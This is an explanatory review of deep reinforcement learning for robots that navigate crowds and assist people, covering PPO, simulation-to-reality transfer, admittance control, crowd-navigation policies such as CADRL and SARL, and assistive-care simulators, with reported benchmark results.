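# Deep reinforcement learning for robots that work around people: applications and robustness

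## How does deep reinforcement learning train a robot, and what changes when people are present?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. Deep reinforcement learning does this with neural networks, which can work from rich inputs such as camera images and laser scans. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) surveys what the method has achieved outside simulators, including its use in commercial four-legged robots and champion-level racing drones. Researchers have also applied it to robots that walk through crowds, help patients or take objects from a person's hand. The survey found fewer successes in these tasks than in walking or handling objects, mainly because human behaviour is hard to record and to reproduce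 in training. Most robots that work around people practise with simulated people, and they may do badly with real people who behave differently.

### The basic terms, in one task

Suppose a small wheeled robot has to drive ten metres down an office corridor to a door. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, such as the position and speed of the robot and of anything else in the corridor. The robot receives only an *observation* of that state, here a laser scan and its measured wheel speeds. Several times a second it takes an *action*, which sets its forward speed and turning rate, and receives a *reward*. The designer writes the reward function, which might give 1 point per metre of progress and 10 points for reaching the door, and deduct 10 for hitting something. An *episode* is one run from the start until the robot reaches the door, hits something or runs out of time.

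The *return* is the sum of the rewards in one episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count in the robot's training. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, found that 0.97 worked well for teaching a humanoid robot to walk at a commanded speed and 0.99 for teaching it to follow a long recorded human motion. A reward 100 steps away keeps about 5% of its weight at 0.97 and about 37% at 0.99.

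A *policy* is the rule, here a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into its next action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. To help the search, most algorithms train a second network, the *value function*, which estimates the return the current policy will collect from a given state onwards. The value is high when a robot is two metres from the door with a clear path, and low when it is driving fast at a wall, even before it crashes. An action's *advantage* is the return that followed it minus the return the value function predicted. For example, if the prediction was 8 points and braking led to 9.5, braking had an advantage of +1.5.

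### What a PPO update does

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm for training policies that move from a simulator to a real robot. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a loop. Many copies of the robot run the current policy for a fixed number of steps and log their observations, actions and rewards. The algorithm then computes an advantage for every logged action. It adjusts the policy network's weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. It also adjusts the value function to bring its predictions closer to the observed returns. After several passes over the same batch, it discards the batch and collects new data with the updated policy.

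Repeated passes carry a risk. The advantages describe the policy that gathered the data, and a large step away from that policy makes them unreliable. PPO therefore removes the incentive for large steps. Let ρ be the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, and A its advantage. PPO maximises the average over the batch of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, suppose the old policy braked with probability 0.30 in some situation and braking turned out well. Raising the probability to 0.36 improves the objective; raising it further adds nothing. If braking turned out badly, the gain stops at 0.24. The minimum keeps the full penalty for any change that makes matters worse, so later passes can still undo a step in the wrong direction.

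Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result obtained as 1. The average score was 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the step. The second average was negative because of one task, a running two-legged "half cheetah", where unlimited steps left the robot worse than random. Algorithms that keep and reuse old data now compete with PPO. Seo and colleagues used them to train humanoids to walk in 15 minutes on one graphics card, and the trained robots coped with simulated shoves every one to three seconds, which PPO struggled with. The choice of algorithm matters little for what follows, because they all raise the return in the environment that supplies the data.

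### Training in simulation and moving to a real robot

The robot usually learns in a simulator. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) explains that real robots are expensive, need people to supervise and reset them, can hurt someone while they learn, and never repeat an experiment exactly. A simulator runs thousands of robots in parallel, faster than real time. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) reports that training takes minutes on consumer hardware instead of days.

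The drawback of training in simulation is the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and the real environment. In simulation, contacts and friction follow simplified formulas, sensor readings have too little noise, and motors respond instantly. A policy can earn a high return by exploiting these errors, and its return then drops on the real robot. Engineers can shrink the gap through *system identification*, which means measuring the real robot's masses, delays and friction and copying them into the simulator. They can also make the policy less sensitive to the gap with *domain randomization*, which varies the simulator during training so that real conditions are likely to fall within the range covered. Seo and colleagues varied mass, friction, motor gains and action delay, and pushed the robot at random. Engineers then repeatedly test the policy on hardware, see what fails,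 correct the simulator and retrain.

Randomizing training conditions protects a robot only against the kinds of variation its designers thought to include. *Physical AI* (2026) makes this point about a form of randomization that automatically widens and narrows the range of each condition, and warns that success under calibrated conditions does not guarantee transfer to untested environments.

People are the hardest part of the world to simulate. Friction is a single number with a plausible range, but nobody has a comparably short list of numbers whose ranges would cover how people behave. The simulated person with whom a robot policy is trained or tested is called a *human model*. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, it is usually a simplified agent with preset motion patterns and a few basic reactions to the robot. A policy can exploit wrong assumptions in that agent just as it can exploit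 wrong friction. Tang and colleagues found that some researchers write the model by hand, which works when the behaviour is simple, and that others learn one from data such as motion capture. A few train the robot with real people instead, but they keep to simple tasks or start from a policy that is already good, because each trial takes somebody's time.

### The classical law for physical contact

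Engineers had a method for robots in contact with people long before deep reinforcement learning. In *admittance control*, a sensor measures the force a person applies, and the controller computes how an imaginary object would move under that force:

M x″ + D x′ + K x = F

F is the measured force and x is the displacement the robot should make; x′ and x″ are its speed and acceleration. The designer chooses the virtual mass M, damping D and stiffness K. Motors then make the arm follow the computed motion, so a heavy industrial arm can feel light to push. Keemink, van der Kooij and Stienen (2018), in *Admittance control for physical human–robot interaction*, contrast this method, admittance control, with impedance control, which measures motion and applies force in response.

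With M = 5 kg, D = 20 N·s/m and K = 0, a steady push of 10 newtons brings the arm towards 0.5 metres per second, and most of the change in speed happens within a quarter of a second. Setting K to zero is common when a person leads the arm by hand, and *Compliance while resisting* (2025) does so because a spring would pull the arm back towards a set position.

It is difficult to choose one set of numbers that suits every user. A low virtual mass makes the robot arm easy to move, but Keemink and colleagues note that it also makes the robot unstable when the person stiffens their own arm. A robot and a person who are each stable alone can become unstable once coupled. Many controllers therefore change the numbers during the task. *On the Analysis of Stability, Sensitivity and Transparency in Variable Admittance Control* (2025) reviews an earlier experiment in which varying the damping while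 holding the mass constant gave the best compromise between stability and human effort.

A learned policy can take over some or all of this law. *A survey on deep reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction* (Yu, 2026) describes designs that keep the equation and use the network only to adjust M, D and K continually. In *residual* designs, the classical controller computes a command and the network adds a correction to it. In other designs, the network replaces the equation entirely and maps force and state directly to motion. Each step adds flexibility but loses some assurance. Engineers who keep the mass-and-damper form can still use a passivity argument, a proof about energy, to show that contact stays stable, but they lose that argument if the network learns the full stiffness profile.

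### Three ways to include the person

When a person walks down the corridor towards the wheeled robot, the simplest approach is to treat the person as part of the environment. The simulator's rule for how the state changes after each robot action then includes the person's steps along with friction and walls. The robot needs no explicit theory of the person, which is why the approach appeals to Yu. But the mathematics assumes that the rule stays fixed, while real people tire, lose interest and adapt to the robot.

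A *Markov game* treats the person as a second player. The next state and the rewards depend on both players' actions, so the value of a robot's action depends on what the person does at the same moment. This lets the designer model a pedestrian who responds to the robot's choices. But the designer usually has to assume that the person is rational and follows a stable policy that the robot can infer, and Yu objects that the groups in most experiments are too small to test that assumption.

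*Quantifying Assistive Robustness Via the Natural-Adversarial Frontier* (He, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) uses a third formulation for robots that assist people, the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP). "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own observations. Both agents receive the same reward, but the robot does not observe everything the reward depends on. In the paper's itch-scratching task, the person knows where the itch is, and the robot must infer its location from the person's movements. In the corridor, the pedestrian might be heading for a doorway on the north side. The robot would do better to leave that side free, but it can infer where the person is going only from their first few steps.

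### Why training gives a best response to one person

The table shows what all three formulations mean in practice. Suppose the corridor runs east to west, each agent commits to one side, and both receive the return shown.

| | Person keeps north | Person keeps south |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot keeps north** | −10 | 10 |
| **Robot keeps south** | 10 | −10 |
| **Robot stops and waits** | 4 | 4 |

Viewed as a game, this situation has two good outcomes, in which the robot and the person keep to opposite sides, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer either one. The robot's best choice therefore depends on which side the person usually keeps to. Suppose the human model keeps south with probability p. The robot's expected return is then 20p − 10 for keeping north, 10 − 20p for keeping south, and 4 for waiting. Keeping north is best when p is above 0.7, keeping south is best when p is below 0.3,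 and waiting is best in between.

If the designer trains the robot with a simulated pedestrian who keeps south 90% of the time, the robot learns to keep north and earns 8 on average. In a building where people keep north 90% of the time, that robot earns −8, the worst result of the three options. The training worked correctly. It found the *best response* to the simulated pedestrian, which is the policy that earns the highest return against one fixed policy of the other agent, but the people in the building follow a different policy.

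The same holds for long tasks with many steps. Write a for the robot's action, b for the person's, h(b | s) for the probability that the human model takes action b in state s, and T for the rule that gives the next state s′ from both actions. Averaging over the person's actions gives

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ h(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b), summed over b,

and the same averaging turns the joint reward into a reward for the robot alone. The person has disappeared into P, and what remains is an ordinary one-agent problem that PPO can solve. (If the human model has a memory or a hidden goal, that goes into the state too, and the robot may see only part of it.) He and colleagues define the assistive robot's policy in just this way, as the one that maximises the shared reward with a given human policy, and note that training against a human model typically produces such a best response.

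Unlike the table, a real policy reacts to what the person does, but it learns those reactions from simulated people too. If the simulated pedestrian always steps aside at three metres, a robot can earn the highest return by holding its course until then. Training does not reward it for preparing for someone who never steps aside.

### Sharing space, sharing a task, and physical contact

How much the human model matters depends on the kind of task. When a robot only *shares space* with people, as in a crowd, they have separate goals and the people take no part in the robot's work. Tang and colleagues observe that this makes it easier to model people by hand or to train the robot around real people, and they link it to the successful real-world systems in this group. When a robot and a person *share a task*, such as packing a box, the robot's return depends directly on what the person does.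 The person also has to stay attentive throughout, so live training takes a lot of human effort. The projects in the survey generally learned a human model from recorded data, then trained the robot against it in simulation.

In *physical contact*, the robot and the person exert forces on each other, and a human model that gets the path of an arm right can still get its stiffness wrong. Some jobs belong to more than one group. A handover, for example, is a shared task that includes a moment of contact. Yu's comparison of methods suggests that richer assumptions about the person have not yet brought practical benefits. Controllers that learn only the parameters of the admittance law need minutes of contact data from a single user and run on standard industrial arms, while methods that model the person as a rational second player have produced almost no deployed systems.

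## How are robots trained to move through crowds?

Robots have moved among the public since the late 1990s, when the tour guides RHINO and MINERVA drove around museums in Bonn and Washington, but dense crowds remained difficult. Planning software predicted where each person would go, then searched for a route that avoided every predicted path, and in a busy room it often found none. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) called this the *freezing robot problem*. Once the surroundings become complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or swerves even though a usable path typically exists. Much of the later work on learned crowd navigation tried to solve this problem.

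### Why better prediction does not stop the freezing

Forecasts of where a person will be become less certain further into the future. A person walking at 1.3 metres per second could be anywhere within 2.6 metres of their present position after two seconds and within 6.5 metres after five, when the areas that just a few people could reach would fill a lobby.

Trautman (2013) showed in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* that even perfect forecasts of people's paths are not enough. If a group is walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, and the robot knows the exact path each member will take, it finds no gap and either stops or drives all the way round. The people would have let it through, but a forecast that treats each person separately does not account for that. In one cafeteria run, the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

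Trautman instead forecast the robot's path and the people's paths together, giving more weight to combinations in which everyone makes some room. He tested this method in a Caltech dining hall at peak hours and collected data on 488 runs. The best version did about as well as a human driving the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that left out cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. This is good evidence that a robot in a dense crowd has to count on people to step aside. The drawback is that people may not do so, whether through inattention or on purpose.

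### Two hand-written models of a pedestrian

Engineers who train a robot in simulation also have to simulate how people move. Most use one of two formulas that predate deep reinforcement learning.

Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, treat a walker as if forces were acting on them:

acceleration = (v* − v)/τ + push from other people + push from walls + pull of attractions

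Here v* is the velocity the person wants, v is their current velocity, and τ sets how quickly they correct the difference. With τ = 0.5 s, someone standing still who wants to walk at 1.3 m/s initially accelerates at 2.6 m/s². The forces represent the person's own motivation to move, not physical forces acting on them. Simulated crowds that follow these forces reproduce several collective patterns seen in real crowds.

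In *optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA), each agent has a preferred velocity that points straight at its goal. At every step, the agent rules out velocities that would soon lead to a collision and takes the remaining one closest to its preference. "Reciprocal" means that each agent makes half of the correction. If two walkers approach head-on and will collide unless their sideways velocities differ by 0.4 m/s, each shifts by 0.2 m/s. If one of them ignores the rule, the other has made only half of the necessary change. It can correct further at the next step, but by then it has less room. Malmir, Rahmati and colleagues (2027), in *TASC*, a paper on a commercial service robot, point out that real pedestrians do not reliably make their half of the correction, and that ORCA fails when they don't.

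Engineers can use either formula to steer the robot itself, and many have. *Socially Aware Navigation for Mobile Robots* (Kabir and Mysorewala, 2025) classes both as reactive methods, which respond to people's current positions without predicting or learning anything. Learned navigation also uses the formulas to model people, so the robot learns a best response to walkers who follow one of them.

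### CADRL and its successor

Joint forecasts like Trautman's take a lot of computation while the robot is moving. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, moved that computation into training. Their system, CADRL, learns a value function for two agents. Its neural network receives the agent's own position, velocity, size, goal, preferred speed and heading, and the other agent's position, velocity and size. To choose a movement, CADRL tries 35 candidate velocities. For each one, it projects both agents one second ahead, assuming the other agent keeps its present velocity, and adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the projected situation. It then chooses the velocity with the highest total.

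Training began with 500 paths generated by ORCA and continued with two copies of the network steering around each other. In this second stage, an agent often learned to drive straight at its goal and rely on the other to give way. To discourage this, Chen and colleagues subtracted 0.1 from the training value whenever an agent arrived quickly and its partner arrived late.

CADRL's network takes only one neighbour as input at a time, so in a crowd CADRL scores each candidate velocity against every neighbour separately and keeps the lowest score. It then chooses the velocity whose lowest score is highest. If velocity A scores 0.7 against one person and 0.3 against another, while velocity B scores 0.5 and 0.45, CADRL chooses B. This is a cautious way to handle individuals, but it can miss their combined effect, since two people may each leave enough room to pass and still close the gap between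 them.

In random tests with eight agents, CADRL agents took an average of 0.54 seconds longer than a straight trip at full speed, compared with 0.96 seconds longer for ORCA agents. All the agents in a given test ran the same method, so these figures describe how a robot performs among others that cooperate in the same way. Chen and colleagues also showed a CADRL agent avoiding one that kept walking in a straight line, where the CADRL agent had to veer further than it did with a cooperative partner.

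Two years later, Everett, Chen and How (2018), in *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed both the worst-neighbour rule and the assumption of constant velocity. They used a *recurrent* network, which processes a list of any length one item at a time and keeps a running summary. It processes the neighbours from farthest to nearest, so that the nearest has the most recent influence on the summary. From that summary, the policy directly outputs a probability for each of 11 combinations of speed and turn, without projecting the neighbours' motion forward. Everett and colleagues ran it on a robot that moved among pedestrians at walking speed. They describe the method as free of assumptions about how other agents behave. The decision rule makes no such assumptions, but the policy was trained among simulated agents, many of them running the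 same policy.

### How SARL chooses a movement

Someone four metres away who is about to cross the robot's path matters more than someone two metres away who is walking off. Reading neighbours in order of distance misses this because it assumes that the nearest person matters most. *Crowd-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2018), by a different group from the one behind CADRL, introduced SARL, a system in which the network learns whom to take into account. SARL became a standard point of comparison.

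The inputs are similar to CADRL's. The coordinate system has the robot at its origin and one axis pointing toward the robot's goal. The robot's entry holds its distance to the goal, preferred speed, velocity and radius. Each person's entry holds their position, velocity, radius, distance from the robot, and the sum of their radius and the robot's. These entries omit people's goals because the robot cannot observe them.

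Three modules then turn the entries into a value.

The *interaction module* handles one person at a time. A small neural network combines the robot's entry with that person's and produces a list of numbers, h, that describes their encounter. In the full version of SARL, the network also receives a local map, a four-by-four grid of one-metre cells centred on the person, which records how many others are in each cell and how they are moving. With the map, the network can account for the chance that a pedestrian may swerve towards the robot to avoid somebody else.

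The *pooling module* merges these descriptions. Another network gives each person an attention score α, based on their own encounter and on the average over the whole crowd. The program converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum:

wᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σ exp(αₖ),  c = Σ wᵢhᵢ

If three people score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. The result c has the same length for three people as for thirty. In one crowded scene that Chen and colleagues examined, the person about to come closest to the robot received the highest weight, ahead of the person nearest at that moment. A nearby person who was walking away received a low weight.

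The *planning module* is the final network. It takes c and the robot's own entry as input and outputs the value of the whole situation. To choose a movement, the program evaluates 80 options, covering 5 speeds in each of 16 directions. For each one, it adds the immediate reward to the discounted value of the situation that would follow, and the robot makes the movement with the highest total.

Training has two stages. First, ORCA steers the robot through 3,000 episodes and the network learns to predict the returns that followed, which gives it a rough estimate of how good each situation is. The robot then practises for 10,000 episodes among simulated pedestrians, who also follow ORCA, with settings that vary from person to person. In this stage the robot moves at random half the time at first, and later a tenth of the time, to discover options that ORCA would not have tried.

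After each movement, the value of the old situation should equal the reward plus the discounted value of the new one. Suppose the network valued a situation at 0.40, and one second later, with no reward in between, the robot reaches one valued at 0.50. With a discount of 0.9 per second, the first value should have been 0.45, so the algorithm adjusts the network's weights to move its estimate toward 0.45. Training took about ten hours on an ordinary desktop processor.

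During training, SARL gets people's exact next positions from the simulator. A robot in a real corridor doesn't have this information, so SARL still has to predict people's movements there, though only one step ahead.

### What SARL's reward trades off

The reward has four cases:

- −0.25 if the robot collides with someone, which ends the episode
- −0.1 + d/2 for each step in which the smallest gap d between robot and person is under 0.2 metres
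- 1 for reaching the goal
- 0 otherwise

The closeness penalty falls from 0.1 at the point of contact to zero at 20 centimetres. Delay reduces the robot's reward only through discounting, by a factor of 0.9 per second for a robot whose preferred speed is 1 m/s. The reward for arriving is 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 after 10 seconds and 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28 after 12 seconds, a difference of about 0.07. By comparison, the penalty for one step at 10 centimetres from a person is 0.05.

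If the robot is ten seconds from its goal and can save two seconds by spending one step 10 centimetres from a person, the reward favours the close pass. Two such steps would lower the reward by about 0.10, enough to favour the detour. With only two seconds left to travel, however, a two-second delay lowers the reward by 0.15, as much as three steps at 10 centimetres. The reward therefore gives the robot a stronger incentive to pass close to people at the end of a trip than at the beginning.

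The same arithmetic applies to collisions. From ten seconds away, an immediate collision incurs a penalty of 0.25 and forfeits the goal reward, now worth 0.35, for a total loss of 0.60. A shortcut that saves two seconds is therefore worth taking as long as the chance of a collision is below about 11%. No operator would accept that risk among real people. SARL's reward does not rule out risky routes, so when it rarely collides in tests, the simulator must usually have offered routes that were both quick and clear. Heavier penalties would lower this threshold, but they also make standing still more attractive, and the robot may start to freeze again.

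A fixed distance of 20 centimetres also doesn't account for how much personal space varies between people and situations. *Socially Integrated Navigation* (Flögel, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to CADRL, SARL and related methods, which treat everyone alike unless retrained. In its design, each simulated person has a personal radius that the robot cannot observe. The robot loses reward when it enters that radius or moves at a different speed from the people nearby, so it has to infer each person's preference from how they move. In simulation, this disturbed the other walkers much less than a fixed rule did. But a designer still has to choose the radii and penalties, which are also assumptions about people.

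### Pedestrians who cannot see the robot

Chen and colleagues tested SARL in a circle-crossing task. The simulated people start on a circle with a radius of four metres and walk to the opposite side, so their paths meet near the centre. The robot must also cross, which would take about eight seconds in a straight line. They ran each method on 500 random cases under two protocols. In the *visible* protocol, people avoid the robot as they avoid each other. In the *invisible* protocol, they avoid each other but do not react to the robot.

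| Method | Success, invisible | Collisions, invisible | Time, invisible | Success, visible | Collisions, visible | Time, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA | 43% | 57% | 10.86 s | 99% | 0% | 12.29 s |
| CADRL | 78% | 22% | 10.80 s | 94% | 3% | 10.82 s |
| Recurrent network | 95% | 3% | 11.82 s | 98% | 2% | 11.29 s |
| SARL | 100% | 0% | 10.55 s | 99% | 1% | 10.58 s |
| SARL with local maps | 100% | 0% | 10.46 s | 100% | 0% | 10.59 s |

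The results in the invisible columns support using attention. Chen and colleagues rebuilt the two older learned methods with the same planning network as SARL, so the differences between the three come mainly from how each combines information about the neighbours. CADRL's worst-neighbour rule led to a collision in more than a fifth of the trips. The recurrent network was much safer but slower, and in one scene it slowed sharply for four seconds while the crowd passed, whereas SARL found a way through the middle. SARL had no collisions in 500 trips, which is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 0.6%.

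A robot's success rate in a crowd simulator depends on the simulated pedestrians as well as the robot. ORCA's success rate rises from 43% to 99% when the pedestrians can see the robot, although the robot runs almost the same program in both cases (the visible version keeps an extra 10 centimetres of distance). Pedestrians who can see the robot also follow ORCA, so they make their half of every correction needed to avoid a collision. When they can't see it, the robot still makes only its own half, and the correction is incomplete.

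The invisible protocol became the usual benchmark. It prevents the robot from succeeding by pushing people aside, and it tests every method against exactly the same human paths, because nothing the robot does can alter them. Chen and colleagues also removed the closeness penalty under this protocol, which leaves collisions as the only reason to avoid anyone. But the protocol removes the cooperation that Trautman found critical in the dining hall, while the simulated people in the visible protocol always cooperate. Real people don't always notice the robot, and they yield to different degrees, so a high score under either protocol is weak evidence of how well a robot will handle unfamiliar pedestrians.

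### Faster walkers

In *SNAP*, Wolfram, Roth and colleagues (2026) ran SARL in a different simulator. They used PPO to train their own policy, which controls the four-legged robot ANYmal, among simulated pedestrians that follow a social-force model with randomly varied settings. Some pedestrians walk in groups, and some slow down for the robot. The policy receives an overhead map of the five-by-five-metre area around the robot instead of a list of people. The map marks obstacles, pedestrians and the type of ground, so the robot can also learn to stay on pavements.

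Wolfram and colleagues compared it with SARL on flat ground with five pedestrians, across 500 trips of up to ten metres per condition. They tested SARL in its original form and after retraining it in their simulator.

| Walking speed of pedestrians | Original SARL | Retrained SARL | SNAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 37% | 59% | 93% |
| 0.9 m/s | 30% | 49% | 78% |
| 1.3 m/s | 19% | 38% | 59% |

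SARL had completed every trip with a crowd of about this size on its own benchmark, where pedestrians could not see the robot. The pedestrians, the robot and its control system all differ between the two tests. Retraining recovered part of the lost performance, which suggests that the original policy was closely fitted to its first simulator. But retraining also replaced SARL's 80 fixed movements with continuous ones and added new reward terms, and these changes may have contributed to the improvement. The group that proposed the rival method also tuned SARL for the comparison.

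All three policies do worse when pedestrians walk faster, which makes the effect of speed harder to dismiss. At 1.3 m/s, an ordinary pace for an adult, the best policy fails in two trips out of five. In a larger arena with 13 pedestrians, SNAP's success rate fell from 84% at 0.5 m/s to 45% at 1.3 m/s. Adding people at a slow pace had a smaller effect, with 82% success for 10 pedestrians and 73% for 16. Wolfram and colleagues attribute the effect of speed to the small map. A person who appears at its front edge at 1.3 m/s reaches the robot's centre in under two seconds, even if the robot stands still. This is probably not the whole explanation, since SARL receives people's positions and velocities directly and also did worse at higher speeds.

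### Larger crowds and the return of freezing

The service robot in *TASC* cannot move sideways, and its designers do not let it reverse, because its sensors face forward. Malmir and colleagues trained its policy with PPO in 10,000 parallel simulations, on about 150 days of robot experience. Like SARL, the policy uses attention to weigh people, but it can also ignore some of them entirely. It also receives an estimate of each person's *time to collision*, which is the gap between the robot and the person divided by the speed at which it is closing. Policies retrained without this estimate succeeded 4 to 7 percentage points less often.

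The pedestrians follow a social-force model, modified so that they stop at random for one to three seconds and react to the robot only when it is within two metres and inside a 200-degree arc in front of them. When they do react, they steer around it without slowing down. Malmir and colleagues ran 10,000 trips for each crowd size.

| Pedestrians | Success | Collisions with people | Ran out of time |
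|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 93.4% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 89.2% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 78.8% | 17.4% | 0.4% |

The remaining failures were mostly collisions with walls. Other attention-based policies also succeed less often as crowds grow. Malmir and colleagues cite MODSRL, whose success rate fell from 99.8% with 5 pedestrians to 95.0% with 10 and 87.4% with 15. They warn against ranking the two systems on these figures, because the robots, pedestrians and rooms all differ.

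TASC has almost eliminated freezing by the usual measure, the number of trips that run out of time, but it has more collisions as a result. The reward deducts 50 points for hitting a person and 50 for failing to arrive in time, so waiting too long is as bad as a collision. Waiting is also risky because the simulated people can walk into the robot. In simulations with ten pedestrians, most collisions involved a pedestrian walking into a robot that was in plain sight. The person was approaching faster than the robot in 78% of collisions, the robot was inside the person's field of view in 94%, and it was moving at less than 0.2 m/s in 38%.

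Malmir and colleagues tested a rule that stops the robot whenever the time to collision falls below a threshold. With ten pedestrians, a half-second threshold lowered the collision rate from 17.4% to 16.4%. A two-second threshold raised it to 30.9%, because people walked into the stationary robot, and 14% of trips ran out of time. Since the simulated pedestrians never slow down, the best response for a policy trained among them is to keep moving. Malmir and colleagues acknowledge that a brief stop is a safer way to fail among real people, most of whom would walk around the robot or wait.

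Neither group has done a count like Trautman's with real people. Wolfram and colleagues sent ANYmal through scenes in which people repeatedly crossed its path. They report that it reached its goal without a collision, but this was a demonstration, and they give no failure rate. Malmir and colleagues ran their policy on the physical service robot at half speed among five virtual pedestrians. The robot could not detect the people actually in the room.

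## How are robots trained to assist people and share tasks with them?

A robot that feeds or dresses someone needs that person to take part, if only by holding still, whereas a robot moving through a crowd does well if people can ignore it. Training an assistive robot therefore requires a simulated person with a body as well as a path, including arm length, joint limits, and muscles that may be weak or shaky. Most groups build this simulated person by hand or train it alongside the robot.

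### Six care tasks in one simulator

*Assistive Gym* (Erickson, Gangaram and colleagues, 2019) is an open-source simulator in which a robot arm helps a person with six tasks: scratching an itch, washing an arm, eating, drinking, putting on the sleeve of a hospital gown, and lifting a dangling arm back onto the bed.

The robot senses its own joint angles, the position of its hand, the force on its hand, and the position of the relevant part of the person's body, such as the elbow or the head. It outputs a small change to each of its seven joint angles ten times a second for 20 seconds.

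The reward adds points for progress and deducts them for treatment a person would dislike. In the scratching task, the robot earns points for bringing its tool close to the itch and making small scratching motions with less than 10 newtons of force. It loses points for moving fast and for pressing anywhere else. With the published weights, a one-armed robot whose hand moves at 0.5 m/s loses 0.25 points per step. Erickson and colleagues call these deductions the person's preferences, but they set the weights themselves and used the same values for everyone.

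The simulated person is a median-sized man or woman with 40 joints. Each new person has one of three limitations: a tremor of up to 20 degrees, muscles with 25% to 100% of normal strength, or joints with 50% to 100% of their normal range. A neural network trained on motion-capture data rules out arm positions that a real shoulder and elbow cannot reach together.

In the simplest version of each task, the person tries to hold still. Each robot learned a separate policy for each task using PPO, over 50,000 episodes. Training took two hours for scratching but about six days for dressing, because cloth is slow to simulate.

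Erickson and colleagues then trained the simulated person as well as the robot. In this *joint training*, the person and the robot each have their own policy network and observations, but they receive the same reward. After each batch of episodes, PPO adjusts both networks, so each policy shifts towards actions that worked well with the other's actions. The simulated person has just enough strength to lift an arm against gravity. In the scratching task, it learned to rotate its arm so that the robot could reach the underside.

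| Task | Success, person holds still | Success, person trained with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Scratching | 54% | 68% |
| Washing | 24% | 81% |
| Feeding | 88% | 99% |
| Drinking | 72% | 79% |
| Dressing | 26% | 89% |
| Lifting an arm | 8% | not tested |

Each figure comes from 100 trials with the best of four robots. Joint training raised the average over the five comparable tasks by 30 percentage points. But each robot was tested with the simulated person it had trained with, after more than eleven days of practice together (50,000 episodes of 20 seconds). The 89% for dressing therefore shows how well the robot can dress a partner who, unlike a new patient, has learned its habits.

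### The same tasks with real people

*Assistive VR Gym* (Erickson, Gu and Kemp, 2020) used virtual reality to put real people in the simulator. Eight volunteers sat in a wheelchair or lay on a bed, and a headset and two hand controllers transferred their movements to the simulated body. The robots ran policies trained with a person who held still. The table gives the success rates of the Jaco, an arm mounted on the wheelchair or beside the bed.

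| Task | Original policy, simulated person | Original policy, real people | Retrained policy, real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 75% | 63% | 45% |
| Drinking | 32% | 0% | 42% |
| Scratching | 48% | 0% | 62% |
| Washing | 28% | 0% | 0% |

In one scratching trial, the robot's arm moved behind the wheelchair instead of towards the itch. Erickson, Gu and Kemp traced such failures mainly to the simulated body. Every simulated man had the same height, as did every simulated woman, and none of them bent at the waist. They retrained the policies with torso lengths that varied over a 20-centimetre range and waist joints tilted by up to 10 degrees. This is domain randomization applied to a person, and it worked because body size, unlike behaviour, can be described by a few numbers with known ranges.

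With simulated people, the retrained policies scored about the same as the originals, so simulation did not show how differently the two would perform with real people. The other robot, the PR2, fared much better in the move to real people. Its average success rate was 46% with simulated people, 50% with real people and 55% after retraining, although it too never succeeded at washing.

These conditions were favourable because the volunteers were able-bodied, aged 19 to 24, and trying to help, and the virtual robot could not press on their skin. Erickson, Gu and Kemp left the study of uncooperative people to future work. A study by He and colleagues has since used the itch-scratching task to search for human movements that make the robot fail.

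### Training a person and a robot to dress together

Dressing benefited most from joint training, and *Learning to Collaborate from Simulation for Robot-Assisted Dressing* (Clegg, Erickson and colleagues, 2019) studies it in more detail. Cloth hides the arm, so the simulated robot has six *capacitive sensors* on its gripper, which detect a body through fabric at up to 15 centimetres. It also senses the force on its gripper, its own joint angles and the positions of the person's joints. Its actions change the target angles of its joints.

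Both policies earn reward as the sleeve moves up the arm and lose it when the garment stretches, the person feels force, or the person's body strays from a comfortable pose. The simulated person's network receives a few numbers describing how weak the person's muscles are, how far the elbow bends, or how strongly the arm moves involuntarily. The robot does not receive these numbers and has to infer the impairment from what it senses.

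Clegg and colleagues trained a robot and a fully able simulated person together, and the pair put on one sleeve in all 100 test episodes. They then gave the simulated person impairments that the pair had not met in training. Involuntary movement made no difference, but success fell to 53% with weak muscles and 57% with a stiff elbow. Pairs trained with these impairments succeeded at least 95% of the time with a stiff elbow and 99% with weak muscles. The first pair's success fell partly because the simulated person had never learned to move with the impairments. Real patients have years of practice with their own weakness, so the experiment probably exaggerates this part of the problem.

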